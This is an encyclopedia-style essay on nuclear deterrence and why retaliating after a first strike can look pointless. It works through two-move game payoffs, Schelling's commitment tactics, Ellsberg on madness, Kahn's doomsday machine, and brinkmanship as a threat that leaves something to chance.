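# Nuclear deterrence and the problem of pointless retaliation

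## Why retaliating after a first strike can look pointless

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation against whoever launches it. A deterrent threat is a declared or implied plan to harm another party if it does what the threatening state wants to prevent. Most of the literature focuses on deterring a first strike, a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side or disarm it before it can respond. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by the state that was struck first. During the Cold War, both superpowers built forces that could survive an attack and hit back. Inference's *Striking Second First* describes the resulting mutual assured destruction as making each side both vulnerable and invulnerable, since its opponent can destroy it but would be destroyed in return.

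Surviving missiles deter an attacker only if the attacker expects someone to fire them. A threat's credibility is the degree to which the threatened party expects it to be carried out, but a nuclear deterrent threat would be carried out only after it had failed to deter. In *The Fate of the Earth*, the journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) argued that a state threatening war before 1945 was ready to fight and hoped to win if the threat failed, so it had a reason to follow through. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, assumes that nobody can win. The second strike exists to prevent the first, so its purpose, Schell wrote, "dissolves the moment the first strike arrives". He asked what rational aim the leaders of a destroyed country, alive in shelters or in command planes with nowhere to land, could have in launching.

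*Optimal Deterrence*, by Brams and Kilgour, raises the worry that a side under attack would seem better off suffering some destruction than retaliating and being destroyed in an all-out exchange. An attacker can work this out too, and if it expects the victim to hold back, it has little to fear.

### A game with two moves

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes this argument's assumptions explicit. The game has two players, an attacker and a defender. The attacker decides whether to launch a first strike. If it does not, the game ends. If it does, the defender sees the strike and decides whether to retaliate. The numbers below, called payoffs, represent how good or bad each outcome is for each player.

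| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | +10 | −1,000 |
| Attack, then retaliation | −1,000 | −1,050 |

The numbers in the table are illustrative, not measured, and a unit in one column has no fixed relation to a unit in the other. A successful attack brings the attacker a modest gain, while retaliation is a catastrophe for the attacker. The defender has already suffered a catastrophe and makes its own position slightly worse by hitting back.

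Backward induction solves a game like this by finding the best last move and then reasoning back to the start. The defender moves last. After a strike, it gets −1,000 if it holds back and −1,050 if it retaliates. The 1,000 is lost either way and retaliating would lose another 50, so a rational defender holds back. The attacker knows the defender's payoffs and knows that the defender is rational, so it expects no retaliation, whatever the defender has threatened. It therefore attacks, because it gets +10 from a strike without retaliation and 0 from not attacking.

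Before an attack (ex ante), retaliation looks like a good plan for the defender. An attacker convinced that it would follow would compare −1,000 with 0 and not attack, so the defender would have 0 instead of −1,000 and would never lose the 50 by retaliating. Once the attack has come (ex post), carrying out the plan would lose the defender 50 and gain nothing. *Credible Commitments in Deterrence & Compellence* (Branislav Slantchev, 2014) traces the temptation to back out to a difference between threats and promises: a threat leaves its maker worse off only if it fails, whereas a promise does so only if it succeeds. This temptation explains the interest in commitment devices, meaning anything that removes or penalises the option of not carrying out the threat.

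The threat does work under another analysis of the same game. Suppose the attacker plans never to attack, and the defender plans to retaliate if attacked. Neither player can do better by changing its own plan while the other's stays fixed. If the attacker attacked, its payoff would fall from 0 to −1,000. The defender gets 0 whether or not it plans to retaliate, because no attack comes. Game theorists call such a pair of plans a Nash equilibrium, and for some time this was their standard test of rational play. Slantchev's lecture *Subgame Perfect Equilibrium* (2014) shows what the test misses, using a crisis game in which one player threatens to answer escalation with escalation, although it would lose 5 by doing so and only 1 by backing down. The threat counts as optimal because the opponent believes it and so never triggers it.

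The economist Reinhard Selten fixed this with a stricter requirement, subgame perfection, under which a strategy must be rational at every point the game could reach, including points it is meant to prevent. The threat to retaliate in the nuclear game fails this requirement because, once the strike has landed, the defender gets −1,050 by retaliating and −1,000 by holding back.

In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare rebuilt the theory of deterrence around Selten's requirement. He calls a threat credible when carrying it out would be rational. He argues that the older, classical theory is inconsistent because it treats states as rational when they are being deterred and as irrational when they threaten mutual destruction. The two-move game has the same inconsistency, since an attacker who holds back for fear of −1,000 expects the defender to knowingly choose the worse of two outcomes.

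Zagare's models also show that a threat can lack credibility and still succeed. In one of them, a challenger can make a demand, the defender concedes or resists, and if it resists, the challenger either fights or backs down. Fighting is the worst outcome for both, so the defender would rather concede than fight. But it can resist safely because it knows the challenger will back down. The challenger foresees that humiliation and never makes the demand. After a nuclear first strike has landed, the attacker can no longer back down, and the defender alone decides whether to retaliate.

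### What "pointless" can mean

People who call retaliation pointless may mean that it gains nothing, that it makes the survivors' position worse, or that it is morally indefensible. These are separate claims, but writers on the subject easily shift from one to another.

Schell's question about the leaders in their shelters shows, at most, that retaliation would gain nothing, which is not enough to defeat the threat. If one number in the table is changed so that the defender gets −1,000 whether or not it retaliates, the defender is indifferent, and backward induction cannot predict what it will do. The pair of plans in which the attacker does not attack and the defender is ready to retaliate then satisfies Selten's requirement. If the defender also values revenge at a single unit, retaliating brings −999 and holding back brings −1,000, so the threat is fully credible again.

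There is also little reason to think the wish to retaliate would be weak. *'Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It'* (2017), an essay on the psychology of revenge, accepts that a second strike cannot undo the damage of the first but argues that the desire for vengeance makes the threat credible. On this account, people take revenge for the satisfaction of it, without calculating its later effects, and potential attackers take the impulse seriously because everyone recognises it in others. If the satisfaction is worth more than 50 to the defender in the original game, the table misstates what the defender wants, and the paradox disappears. The essay bases its argument on the behaviour of primates and the evolution of small human groups. It is hard to say whether the argument applies to a head of government deciding on a second strike, because the only country ever to suffer a nuclear attack, Japan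 in 1945, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

The threat fails, then, only if retaliation has a downside large enough to outweigh the wish for revenge. Several downsides might be large enough.

The most straightforward danger of retaliating is losing the cities that the first strike spared, since an attacker who has kept weapons in reserve can destroy them in response. The potential loss depends on how much is left. Schell's leaders, who have no nation, have nothing of this kind to lose. The potential loss is greatest after a terrible but incomplete attack, such as one aimed at missile fields and air bases. The conflict between threat and self-interest is therefore sharper there than after the total destruction that writers usually choose to illustrate it.

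Fallout and wider environmental damage are another possible reason not to retaliate. Schell thought that the retaliatory strike might finally break the ecosphere and drive humanity extinct. This harm would still matter to the defender's leaders after their own country was destroyed, if they cared about people elsewhere. Its size would depend heavily on how many weapons they fired and at what.

Most of the people a second strike would kill had no part in the decision to attack. Their deaths lower the defender's payoff only if the defender gives them weight. Killing them would be just as wrong if the defender's government were wholly indifferent to foreign lives, so moral indefensibility has to be kept separate from the other two meanings. Retaliation might even do the survivors some good, say by destroying missiles that the attacker had held back, and still be indefensible because of the millions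 it killed. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* builds its paradoxes on the observation that carrying out the retaliation could well be morally wrong. In the two-move game, a conscience lowers the defender's payoff from retaliating below −1,050, so an attacker who knows of it has less to fear.

Some strategists have denied that a second strike is pointless in any of these ways. They argued that a country hit by a first strike should fight on and win, with forces designed for the purpose. In the table, this gives retaliation a payoff above −1,000. Schell replied that victory does not become possible just because a doctrine depends on it, and that an attack of several thousand megatons would annihilate any country many times over. He is surely right about an attack on that scale. After a much smaller attack, however, destroying the attacker's remaining weapons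 might save lives. In that case, a second strike would have an ordinary military purpose and pose no puzzle.

### How likely retaliation has to be

The attacker in the game strikes because it is certain that the defender will hold back, though it might also strike if it were less certain.

Let p be the probability, in the attacker's estimation, that the defender retaliates. An attack then brings +10 with probability 1 − p and −1,000 with probability p. Its expected payoff is

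10 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 10 − 1,010p.

Not attacking brings 0, so the threat deters when the expected payoff from attacking, 10 − 1,010p, is less than 0. This happens when p, the probability of retaliation, exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent. In general, if an unanswered attack gains G and an answered one loses L, the threat deters when p exceeds G/(G + L).

The threshold is so low because the attacker could lose a hundred times what it could gain, and it changes with the payoffs. If the attacker valued success at 500 instead of 10, p would have to exceed one third. If the first strike destroyed most of the defender's missiles, so that the attacker could lose only 50 to retaliation, the threshold would be 10/60, or about 17 per cent. Forces that survive an attack therefore contribute a good deal to deterrence, even when the will to use them is in doubt.

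The calculation also assumes that an attacker who waits is safe. Daniel Ellsberg dropped that assumption in his RAND Corporation paper *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). In his model, each superpower chooses between striking and waiting, and he asks how probable an enemy strike must be for a government to be indifferent between the two. Adding this risk to the two-move game raises the probability of retaliation needed to deter an attack. If the attacker sees a 5 per cent chance that waiting will end in a surprise attack, with a payoff of −1,000, then waiting is worth −50 to it, and the required probability rises from 1 per cent to about 6 per cent.

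A rational defender with the payoffs in the table retaliates with probability zero, which is below even the 1 per cent needed to deter an attack. But an attacker cannot be certain of the defender's payoffs, and that uncertainty may be enough to deter it. An attacker who saw a 1 in 50 chance that the other side's leaders would put revenge above their remaining interests would already have reason enough not to strike. Schell himself concluded that it was "really an open question" whether the surviving leaders would retaliate. This is hard to reconcile with his stronger claim that, as far as deterrence theory is concerned, neither side has a reason not to strike first. If the question is open, the probability of retaliation is far above 1 per cent, which is more than enough to deter an attack when the stakes are this high. The backward-induction argument is sound, but it applies in full only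 when the attacker can predict the defender's restraint almost perfectly.

### Threats on behalf of an ally

Much of the Cold War debate concerned a threat made to protect allies rather than the homeland. The United States had undertaken to answer a Soviet attack on Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Thomas Schelling used the national boundary as a first approximation for separating the two kinds of threat. He argued that threats to defend the homeland are inherently credible even if unspoken, while a state has to work to make its threats on behalf of anything abroad persuasive. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) set aside the protection of allies as an "admittedly difficult problem" before turning to the forces needed to deter an attack on the United States itself.

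Unlike the defender in the two-move game, a state that answers an attack on its ally still has its own cities, and using nuclear weapons invites their destruction. NATO expected to lose a full-scale conventional war in Europe, and Arms Control Wonk (2017) asks how credible an American nuclear response could be if it entailed national suicide. Suppose, again for illustration, that the protector loses 100 if it loses the ally and 1,000 if it responds with nuclear weapons and the Soviets reply. Carrying out the threat then leaves it 900 worse off, compared with 50 for the defender of its own devastated homeland. A wish for revenge just strong enough to justify retaliation in the homeland case would be far too weak here, and the wish is likely to be weaker when the dead are another state's citizens. *'Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It'* offers this as part of the reason states put small contingents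 on allied soil. Slantchev explains the American troops in Europe similarly: they could not have defeated the Red Army, but an invasion would have had to kill them, and no American government could have treated that as a purely European matter.

Schelling described homeland threats as inherently credible, which he offered as a very tentative approximation. It fits most attacks well enough, since an invaded country still has nearly everything to fight for. The two-move game seems to contradict it because the game describes the special case in which the attack has already destroyed what the threat was meant to protect. A country protecting an ally has the opposite problem, because it still has nearly everything to lose. The attacker also has more to gain, since Western Europe would have been a larger prize than the 10 units in the table. At 100 units the threshold becomes 100/1,100, or about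 9 per cent, so the protector has to make its threat roughly nine times as believable while having far more reason not to carry it out.

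## Massive retaliation, binding commitments and the doomsday machine, 1946–1960

The first writers on nuclear strategy worried less about whether a victim would want to retaliate than about whether it could. Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb regarded it as a weapon for aggressors. Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale, replied that this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation. In *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) concluded that the chief purpose of the armed forces, which had been to win wars, must now be to avert them. The United States therefore had to guarantee that it could retaliate in kind against an atomic attack. He thought a good chance of retaliation, rather than certainty, would be enough to deter an aggressor, as would the mere belief in such a chance, because "the prediction is more important than the fact".

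Brodie wanted a retaliatory force isolated from the rest of the country, with its bombs underground on scattered reservations and its own communications system. Because the supreme command might be dead or out of contact, the force's commander would have enough autonomy to act once he had established with certainty that atomic bombs were hitting the country. This would allow retaliation if the commander could not get orders, but it would not help if a surviving government saw no point in giving them. Brodie had less reason to worry about that case because he expected the war to continue after the first bombs, with invasions to mount and repel, so a retaliatory strike would still have had a military use.

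### A threat too large to believe

In January 1954 the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would now depend mainly on a capacity "to retaliate instantly by means and at places of our choosing" (quoted in TIME's *The New Focus*, 1954). The policy became known as massive retaliation. In the text of the speech in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Dulles argued that no local defence could by itself contain the land power of the Communist world, and that an aggressor with plenty of troops might attack if it expected to face only troops. He also wanted "a maximum deterrent at a bearable cost", and nuclear weapons were cheaper than armies.

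William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton, objected later that year in *The Requirements of Deterrence* that the other side would not believe the threat. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons by then, so if the United States launched a nuclear strike in response to a minor land grab, it risked a nuclear war over a loss it could tolerate. The threat was even harder to believe than one made on behalf of an ally, because the United States had as much to lose by retaliating and even less to lose by giving way.

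One critic of the speech, in Teaching American History's *Observations on Massive Retaliation*, listed less reliance on local defence as a corollary. This could make the threat more believable. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, pointed out that a readiness to fight limited wars may weaken the threat of massive retaliation because it leaves the threatening state a lesser evil to choose. A government with no troops on the spot can choose only between surrender and nuclear war, though it may still choose surrender.

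Albert Wohlstetter worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. His paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), which reached a wider public in 1959, challenged the assumption, shared by supporters and critics of American defence policy, that general nuclear war was extremely unlikely. An Air & Space Forces Magazine article of the same title summarises him as arguing that a country must base deterrence on the forces it would have left after a first strike, not on all the forces it has. An enemy that can destroy bombers on the runway may be tempted to attack.

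Forces that survive an attack make retaliation possible, but Wohlstetter's argument does not explain why the defender would retaliate, since doing so still leaves it 50 worse off in the two-move game. Survivable forces may even weaken the will to retaliate, because a government that need not fire at once has time to think. Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, wrote that a President whose anger abated for long enough would realise that nothing could undo the damage, and that revenge might then seem less sensible than making the best of a bad situation (collected in John Wohlstetter, *Herman Kahn*, 2010). If Kahn is right, a deterrent that depends on the desire for vengeance is most reliable when the decision is hurried, which is also when a mistake is most likely.

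### Schelling's answer

Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) approached the problem through haggling. A buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows how much the buyer values it, so he has little reason to believe the buyer's claim that he will pay no more than $16,000. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would have left him $3,000 ahead without the bet, but now it would leave him $2,000 worse off. Once the seller has been shown the bet, he can accept $16,000 or keep the house.

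A buyer can win a negotiation by making one of his own options worse. Schelling described the essence of such tactics as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice", and he applied the idea to threats. Some threats only tell the other side what the threatener would do anyway. Schelling considered massive retaliation against small encroachments an example of a more difficult kind, in which the threatener has no incentive to carry out the act either before the event or after it. He does have an incentive to bind himself to it, because if the threat works, he never has to carry it out.

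The defender's commitment has to be conditional, binding it to retaliate if attacked and to hold back otherwise. A commitment to launch in either case would deter nobody, since the attacker would face −1,000 even if it did not attack. Whatever carries out the commitment must therefore be able to detect whether an attack has taken place.

Schelling's essay describes several ways to make a commitment binding. The table below shows how three of them affect the defender's last move. It uses the payoffs of the two-move game where they still apply, and invented figures for the agent and the reputation.

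| Arrangement | Who decides after a strike | Payoff to that decider from holding back | Payoff to that decider from retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | The government | −1,000 | −1,050 |
| Automatic fulfilment | Nobody | Not available | Not applicable |
| Delegation to an agent | The agent | −10 | 0 |
| Reputation worth 100 at stake | The government | −1,100 | −1,050 |

Automatic fulfilment of a threat removes the option of holding back. In Schelling's illustration, a person who visibly carries explosives that will destroy both him and any assailant may deter assault better than one who keeps some control over the explosives. Schelling used "last clear chance", a term from accident law, for the point at which one party can still prevent a collision and the other no longer can. In the nuclear game, the device gives the last clear chance to the attacker, who now compares a payoff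 of 0 for staying put with −1,000 for attacking, and does not attack.

Delegation leaves the option in place but gives the decision to someone with different incentives. Schelling described an agent whose salary or business reputation depends on carrying out the threat and who bears none of the further consequences. An insurance company can threaten to sue more effectively than a private motorist because it has a reputation to maintain for later accidents. *The Strategy of Conflict* mentions a nuclear version, in proposals for "nuclear sharing" that would give the means of retaliation, and the responsibility for it, to whoever was most resolute. This makes sense for an ally under invasion, which has a stronger motive to fire than a protector across the ocean. It is less clear how delegation would work after a first strike on the homeland. A salary would give an officer little reason to retaliate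 once his country had stopped functioning, and if he cares about the surviving cities, he faces much the same choice as the government he replaced.

Staking a reputation on a threat attaches a penalty to backing down. In the two-move game, the penalty has to exceed 50 to make retaliation the better choice. States have tried to create such penalties by treaty, and Schelling suggested that defence pacts between strong and weak nations might best be viewed as "a device for surrendering an embarrassing freedom of choice". The penalty could be large, because a protector's other allies would see it abandon one of them. But Schelling noted that pledging a reputation requires continuity between the present issue and later ones, and the survivors of an all-out attack would have few later disputes in which a reputation for firmness would help them. He recommended dividing a large threat into a series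 of small ones, so that carrying out the first few would teach the other side to take the rest seriously. That works for cuts in foreign aid, one of his examples, but the destruction of Moscow cannot be divided into steps small enough to serve as lessons. Reputation therefore helps most with limited threats and least with the second strike, where the problem of pointless retaliation is most severe.

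All these commitments can be cancelled. The seller of the house could offer the third party a modest sum to call off the bet, and the buyer would no longer be bound. Once a deterrent threat has failed, both sides have an interest in finding a way out of it. An attacker can foresee this, so any visible loophole weakens the threat in advance. Schelling concluded that a threatener who wants maximum credibility should leave as little room as possible for judgment or discretion in carrying out the threat. Taken literally, this means having a machine carry it out automatically.

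### Ellsberg on blackmail and madness

Daniel Ellsberg worked on the same problem but put less weight on machinery. His March 1959 lecture, which RAND later issued as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), treats both blackmail and deterrence as the use of threats to influence someone else's choice. If the victim resists instead of complying, the threatener can accept this or punish it. Punishing the victim usually hurts the threatener too, which makes the threat implausible from the start. Ellsberg listed four ways to make it plausible enough. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it would lose by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. One way to appear irrational is to be irrational, and Ellsberg's example was Hitler.

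Binding and forfeits, Schelling's methods, change what the defender will do. The other two methods can work by changing only what the attacker expects. With the payoffs of the two-move game, even a slight suspicion that the defender will retaliate is enough to deter an attack.

This would seem to make madness useful to a threatener. Ellsberg evidently thought the subject deserved its own lecture, since *Decision Theory*, a list of his papers, includes "The Political Uses of Madness" in the same series. Schelling doubted that a sane person could easily feign madness. In his example, a man at the door threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, and he is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A threatener can also pretend to want revenge enough to accept the harm to itself, but Schelling thought this was easiest for people who really are vengeful.

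A reputation for madness may also make the attacker fear an unprovoked strike. *The Strategy of Conflict* observes that deterrence includes an implicit promise not to destroy an enemy that complies. Suppose the defender's wild behaviour persuades the attacker that it faces a 10 per cent chance of retaliation if it attacks and a 12 per cent chance of being struck if it waits. Attacking is then worth 10 − 1,010 × 0.10 = −91 to it, and waiting is worth −120. The attacker therefore strikes, even though the threat of retaliation is ten times as believable as it would need to be if waiting were safe. Kahn gave a similar warning about forces that look "trigger-happy". According to the passage in John Wohlstetter's compendium, almost all experts on the Soviet Union agreed that the Russians might strike if they believed they were pre-empting an American attack.

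### Kahn's doomsday machine

Kahn took the idea of automatically carrying out a threat to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), part of which Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, built only to destroy all human life. It might sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device. Kahn wrote that, apart from the possibility of coding errors, this would seem to be the "ideal" deterrent to a direct attack.

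Kahn's book says that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable, a list that John Wohlstetter reproduces. The doomsday machine is as frightening as a weapon can be. It is inexorable because no one has to decide anything after the attack. It is persuasive for much the same reason, since an enemy who understands how it works does not have to guess the President's state of mind. At $10 billion, it would be cheap compared with the bomber and missile forces it might replace.

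It is harder to say whether the machine is safe from accidents. In a longer version of the passage, in Quotewise's *Herman Kahn*, Kahn credited it with minimising accidents and miscalculations, even though he had called coding errors an important technical consideration. He may have been thinking of the five-bomb trigger, since a single accidental explosion would not set the machine off. But with such a trigger, an enemy also knows how much it can get away with, and could explode four bombs and stop. Schelling had already noticed that a threatened party can proceed by small steps when the only retaliation threatened is enormous.

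Kahn rejected the machine because it was not controllable. If deterrence failed, it would kill too many people, too automatically, with no chance for anyone to intervene. Giving decision-makers a reliable switch would not have satisfied him either, because he doubted that the United States or NATO would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. He thought most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or even accommodate an enemy to the point of surrender. He had once worried that some colonel would draw up a formal requirement for the device, and was surprised to find that almost everyone rejected it. In the longer version, the exceptions were some scientists and engineers who focused too exclusively on making deterrence effective.

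In one of two variants, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, the United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and a computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. The Soviets would then rush to build a machine and publish a code of their own, and the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side to have a doomsday machine. Schelling had described a smaller version of the same problem, in which two bargainers send binding offers by post and discover too late that both have signed. The side that commits first gains an advantage, so both have reason to hurry, and if both succeed they are bound to incompatible positions.

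Kahn's Homicide Pact Machine would automatically destroy both countries if deterrence failed, while sparing the rest of the world as far as possible. It was closer to actual policy than the Doomsday Machine and had many of the same drawbacks in less extreme form. Kahn remarked that its major advantage was that nobody would be in the bizarre situation of being killed by his own equipment. He thought the arrangement was so dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

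### Secrecy and error

Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) satirized the doomsday machine to make a serious point. In an account published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, a former colleague of Kahn's says that Kubrick took the name and the idea from Kahn after discussing it with him. In the film, the Soviet leader has installed a doomsday machine but has not yet told the world. An American commander sends off his bombers without the President's authority, and a single explosion is enough to trigger the device.

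A secret doomsday machine makes retaliation certain but doesn't change the attacker's estimate of its probability, so the owner accepts the danger without gaining any deterrence. Brodie's remark about prediction and fact also implies that a dummy machine would deter just as effectively if everyone believed in it, with no risk of destroying anything by mistake. Schelling's reason for building a real one would be that a true claim is usually easier to prove than a false one. But a state can hardly let its enemy inspect the machine, so even a real one might leave some doubt.

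Publicity would not have removed the danger of error. The commitment works because no one can call off the retaliation, which also means no one can stop it if it is triggered by mistake. Let *a* be the yearly probability of a deliberate attack without the machine, and *e* that of the machine going off by mistake. Assume, generously, that the machine deters every deliberate attack. Without it, the defender's expected loss is 1,000*a*, since a rational defender would not retaliate after a strike. With it, the expected loss is *e* times the loss when the machine fires.

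In his longer text, Kahn suggested that a system of this kind might multiply the possible casualties by ten. The machine would then be worth having only if *e*, the annual chance of it going off by mistake, were less than *a*/10, where *a* is the annual risk of attack without it. If ordinary forces had already reduced that risk to 1 in 1,000, the machine would have to go off by mistake less than once in 10,000 years on average, which no engineer could establish by testing. Kahn also found that when people had to choose between an invulnerable force with a 1 per cent risk of accidental war and a force that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack, most chose the vulnerable one.

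Two of Kahn's six properties, inexorable and controllable, conflict. An override that lets leaders stop the machine after a false alarm also lets them stop it after a real attack, and an attacker will count on that. But the machine does not have to be perfectly inexorable. Suppose the attacker believes that the leaders would stop it 98 times in 100. The remaining 2 per cent chance of retaliation is still above the 1 per cent threshold for deterrence in the two-move game, and the same override would prevent 98 per cent of accidental firings. Against the attacker that values success at 500, for which the threshold is one third, an override could prevent fewer than two thirds of the accidents. When the attacker has little to gain, Kahn's machine provides far more certainty than deterrence needs, so a threat of uncertain disaster can be enough. Schelling took up such threats next.

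## The threat that leaves something to chance, 1959–1990

Chapters 7 and 8 of *The Strategy of Conflict* deal with threats of uncertain disaster. In chapter 7, which began as a RAND paper in 1959, the threatener commits itself to a lottery with known odds and promises to act on the result. In chapter 8, the threatener takes steps that may lead to war without anyone deciding to start one, and nobody knows the exact odds. Only the second kind of threat avoids the problem of the defender's last move, because the defender doesn't have to choose to carry it out.

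### Threats with a lottery attached

A threat can be too large, even though nobody has to carry out a threat that works. Schelling pointed out that threats sometimes fail, since the threatener may have misjudged its opponent or the opponent may have committed itself before the threat arrived. Such a failure has worse consequences when the threat is larger.

Suppose two states dispute something less than national survival, such as a strip of territory that is worth 30 to the defender, who holds it, and 10 to the challenger, who wants it. A nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,050 for the defender and 1,000 for the challenger. If the defender binds itself to go to war over a seizure, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the challenger will seize the territory anyway, the defender's expected loss is 105. It would do better to give up the territory and lose 30. If it instead binds itself to a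 lottery with a 2 per cent chance of war, and the chance of a seizure is still 10 per cent, its expected loss is only about 5.

A challenger with these payoffs would still be better off leaving the territory alone. Schelling's formula for the smallest lottery that deters gives a threshold of about 1 per cent, the same as in the two-move game.

The lottery reduces the defender's expected loss if deterrence fails, but it doesn't make the threat any easier to believe. If the lottery selects war, the defender would still lose 1,050 by starting it and only 30 by ignoring the result. A randomised threat therefore needs a binding commitment just as much as a certain one does.

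### Losing control on purpose

A state that says it may retaliate usually weakens its threat, because it admits that it still has a choice, and its opponent can guess how it will choose. Chapter 8 describes an exception, in which the final decision "is not altogether under the threatener's control". The state puts its forces on alert, sends troops somewhere dangerous or begins a small local fight. A false alarm, a mechanical failure, panic or a misreading of the other side's intentions may then start a general war. The opponent can no longer dismiss the threat on the grounds that a rational leader would not retaliate, since war might come whatever the leader wants.

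Schelling called this brinkmanship, the deliberate creation of a shared risk of war that neither side fully controls. His best-known analogy for it comes from *Arms and Influence* (1966; retold in Pauly and McDermott, *International Security*, 2022–23). Two climbers are tied together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would die. But one can step closer to the edge, stand on one foot or dance on loose gravel, and the other can end the danger by giving in. The analogy works only if the edge is a curved slope, as Schelling had insisted in 1960, where a climber might slip despite every effort to stay up, because at a sharp edge with firm footing a climber would have to decide to jump.

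He also imagined a mechanical version, a black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts total war if it lands on a certain number. The box's owner shows it to the Soviet government, explains that nobody can switch it off and promises that it will stop when the Soviets meet the owner's demands. The odds are known, as in chapter 7, but nobody has to carry out the threat, because the box does so automatically. It works like a doomsday machine with a small chance of going off each day. In a real crisis there is no such box, and the participants can only guess at the odds.

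A small probability of disaster matters most when a state threatens an opponent to make it undo something, which Schelling called a compellent threat. A state making a deterrent threat can wait for the opponent to move, but one making a compellent threat often has to start hurting both sides immediately and stop when the opponent complies. No sane government would do that if catastrophe were certain. In another of Schelling's examples, someone who says "row, or I'll tip the boat over" is not very convincing, but someone who starts rocking the boat is. The person rocking it can tolerate the danger only because the boat will probably stay upright for a while.

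Schelling used the idea to reinterpret the American troops in Europe. Strategists usually thought of them as a trip wire, which would either set off general war or fail to. He proposed a series of trip wires instead, each connected to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of general war would rise as an invader crossed one after another. On this view, even a local war that the West expected to lose could deter an invader, because it would carry some chance of a much larger one. He concluded that a side losing a limited war might not want to make it as safe as possible. He also gave his opinion that the 1958 landing of American troops in Lebanon had succeeded precisely because it was risky.

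A threat that leaves something to chance keeps its force even when the opponent defies it and nothing happens. If a government ignores a definite threat of war and no war follows, it learns that the threat was empty. But if the threat was only to create a risk of war, the government learns little from surviving the crisis, just as a player learns little from surviving one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette.

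### How much risk is enough

The territorial dispute shows why a threat that carries a small risk of war can be believable when a threat of certain war is not. Let r be the probability that the crisis ends in war if the defender stands firm. Assuming the challenger gives way unless war breaks out first, the defender's expected payoff is −1,050r if it stands firm and −30 if it concedes. The defender will therefore stand firm as long as r is below 30/1,050, or about 2.9 per cent.

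The challenger would get the territory if war did not come, and it weighs the same gain and loss as the attacker in the two-move game. It backs down when r is above 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent. The table shows four levels of risk.

| Risk of war | Challenger's payoff from pressing on | Defender's payoff from standing firm | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +5 | −5 | The defender would run the risk, but it is too small to stop the challenger |
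| 2% | −10 | −21 | The defender runs the risk and the challenger gives way |
| 5% | −41 | −53 | The defender would rather concede and lose 30 |
| 100% | −1,000 | −1,050 | The defender would rather concede and lose 30 |

Any risk between 1 and 2.9 per cent is thus small enough for the defender to run and large enough to make the challenger give way. Later writers call the highest risk a state would run before conceding its "critical risk". (Ellsberg had used the term in 1960 for something else, the threshold for a pre-emptive strike in the model described earlier.)

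The range exists only because the defender cares more about the territory. If the challenger valued it at 30 and the defender at 10, the defender would accept a risk of at most about 1 per cent and the challenger up to 2.9 per cent. The challenger could then use the same method to push the defender out. Brinkmanship favours the side that wants the prize more relative to what it would lose in a war, and that side may well be the aggressor.

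It is also of limited help in making threats on behalf of an ally. In the earlier example, a protector lost 100 if it lost its ally and 1,000 in a nuclear war, so it would accept a risk of war of up to 10 per cent. An attacker to whom the ally was worth 100, and who would lose 1,000 in a war, would back down only if the risk exceeded 9.1 per cent. The threat would therefore work only in the narrow range between 9.1 and 10 per cent, and the protector would have to accept nearly a 1 in 10 chance of nuclear war.

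A frightened challenger might also strike first instead of giving way, and Ellsberg's paper helps show when this is likely. His example was a plan to place unprotected American missiles at fixed sites in Europe. They would have been useful in an American first strike and easy to destroy in a Soviet one, so it would have taken less fear of the other side to make either government prefer attacking. A state that wants its opponent to fear an accident should not create that risk with such weapons, because the opponent can reduce its danger by destroying them.

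### When neither side knows the other's limit

If both governments knew all these numbers, there would be no crisis, because the challenger would see that the defender was willing to run the greater risk and would leave the territory alone. The political scientist Robert Powell therefore modelled brinkmanship as bargaining between states that are unsure of each other's resolve. In *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship*, a chapter of his 1990 book, he stressed that each state in such a crisis can only take steps that make disaster more likely, hoping the other will back down first, and never threatens to cause it deliberately.

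Powell (1987), in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, found that the less resolved state sometimes wins a crisis. He also found that some states become more likely to escalate when their adversary is more resolved.

A calculation much simpler than his models shows how the weaker-willed side can win. Suppose that each further round of the territorial crisis carries a 0.5 per cent chance of war. For the challenger, one more round means about 5 in expected damage, and a gain of 10 if the defender gives up at the end of it. Staying in is worthwhile only if the challenger sees at least an even chance that the defender will give up. The defender faces similar expected damage but has 30 at stake, so it needs only about a 17 per cent chance that the challenger will quit. If the challenger's reputation for stubbornness leads the defender to put that chance at 10 per cent, the defender gives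 up, although it values the territory three times as much.

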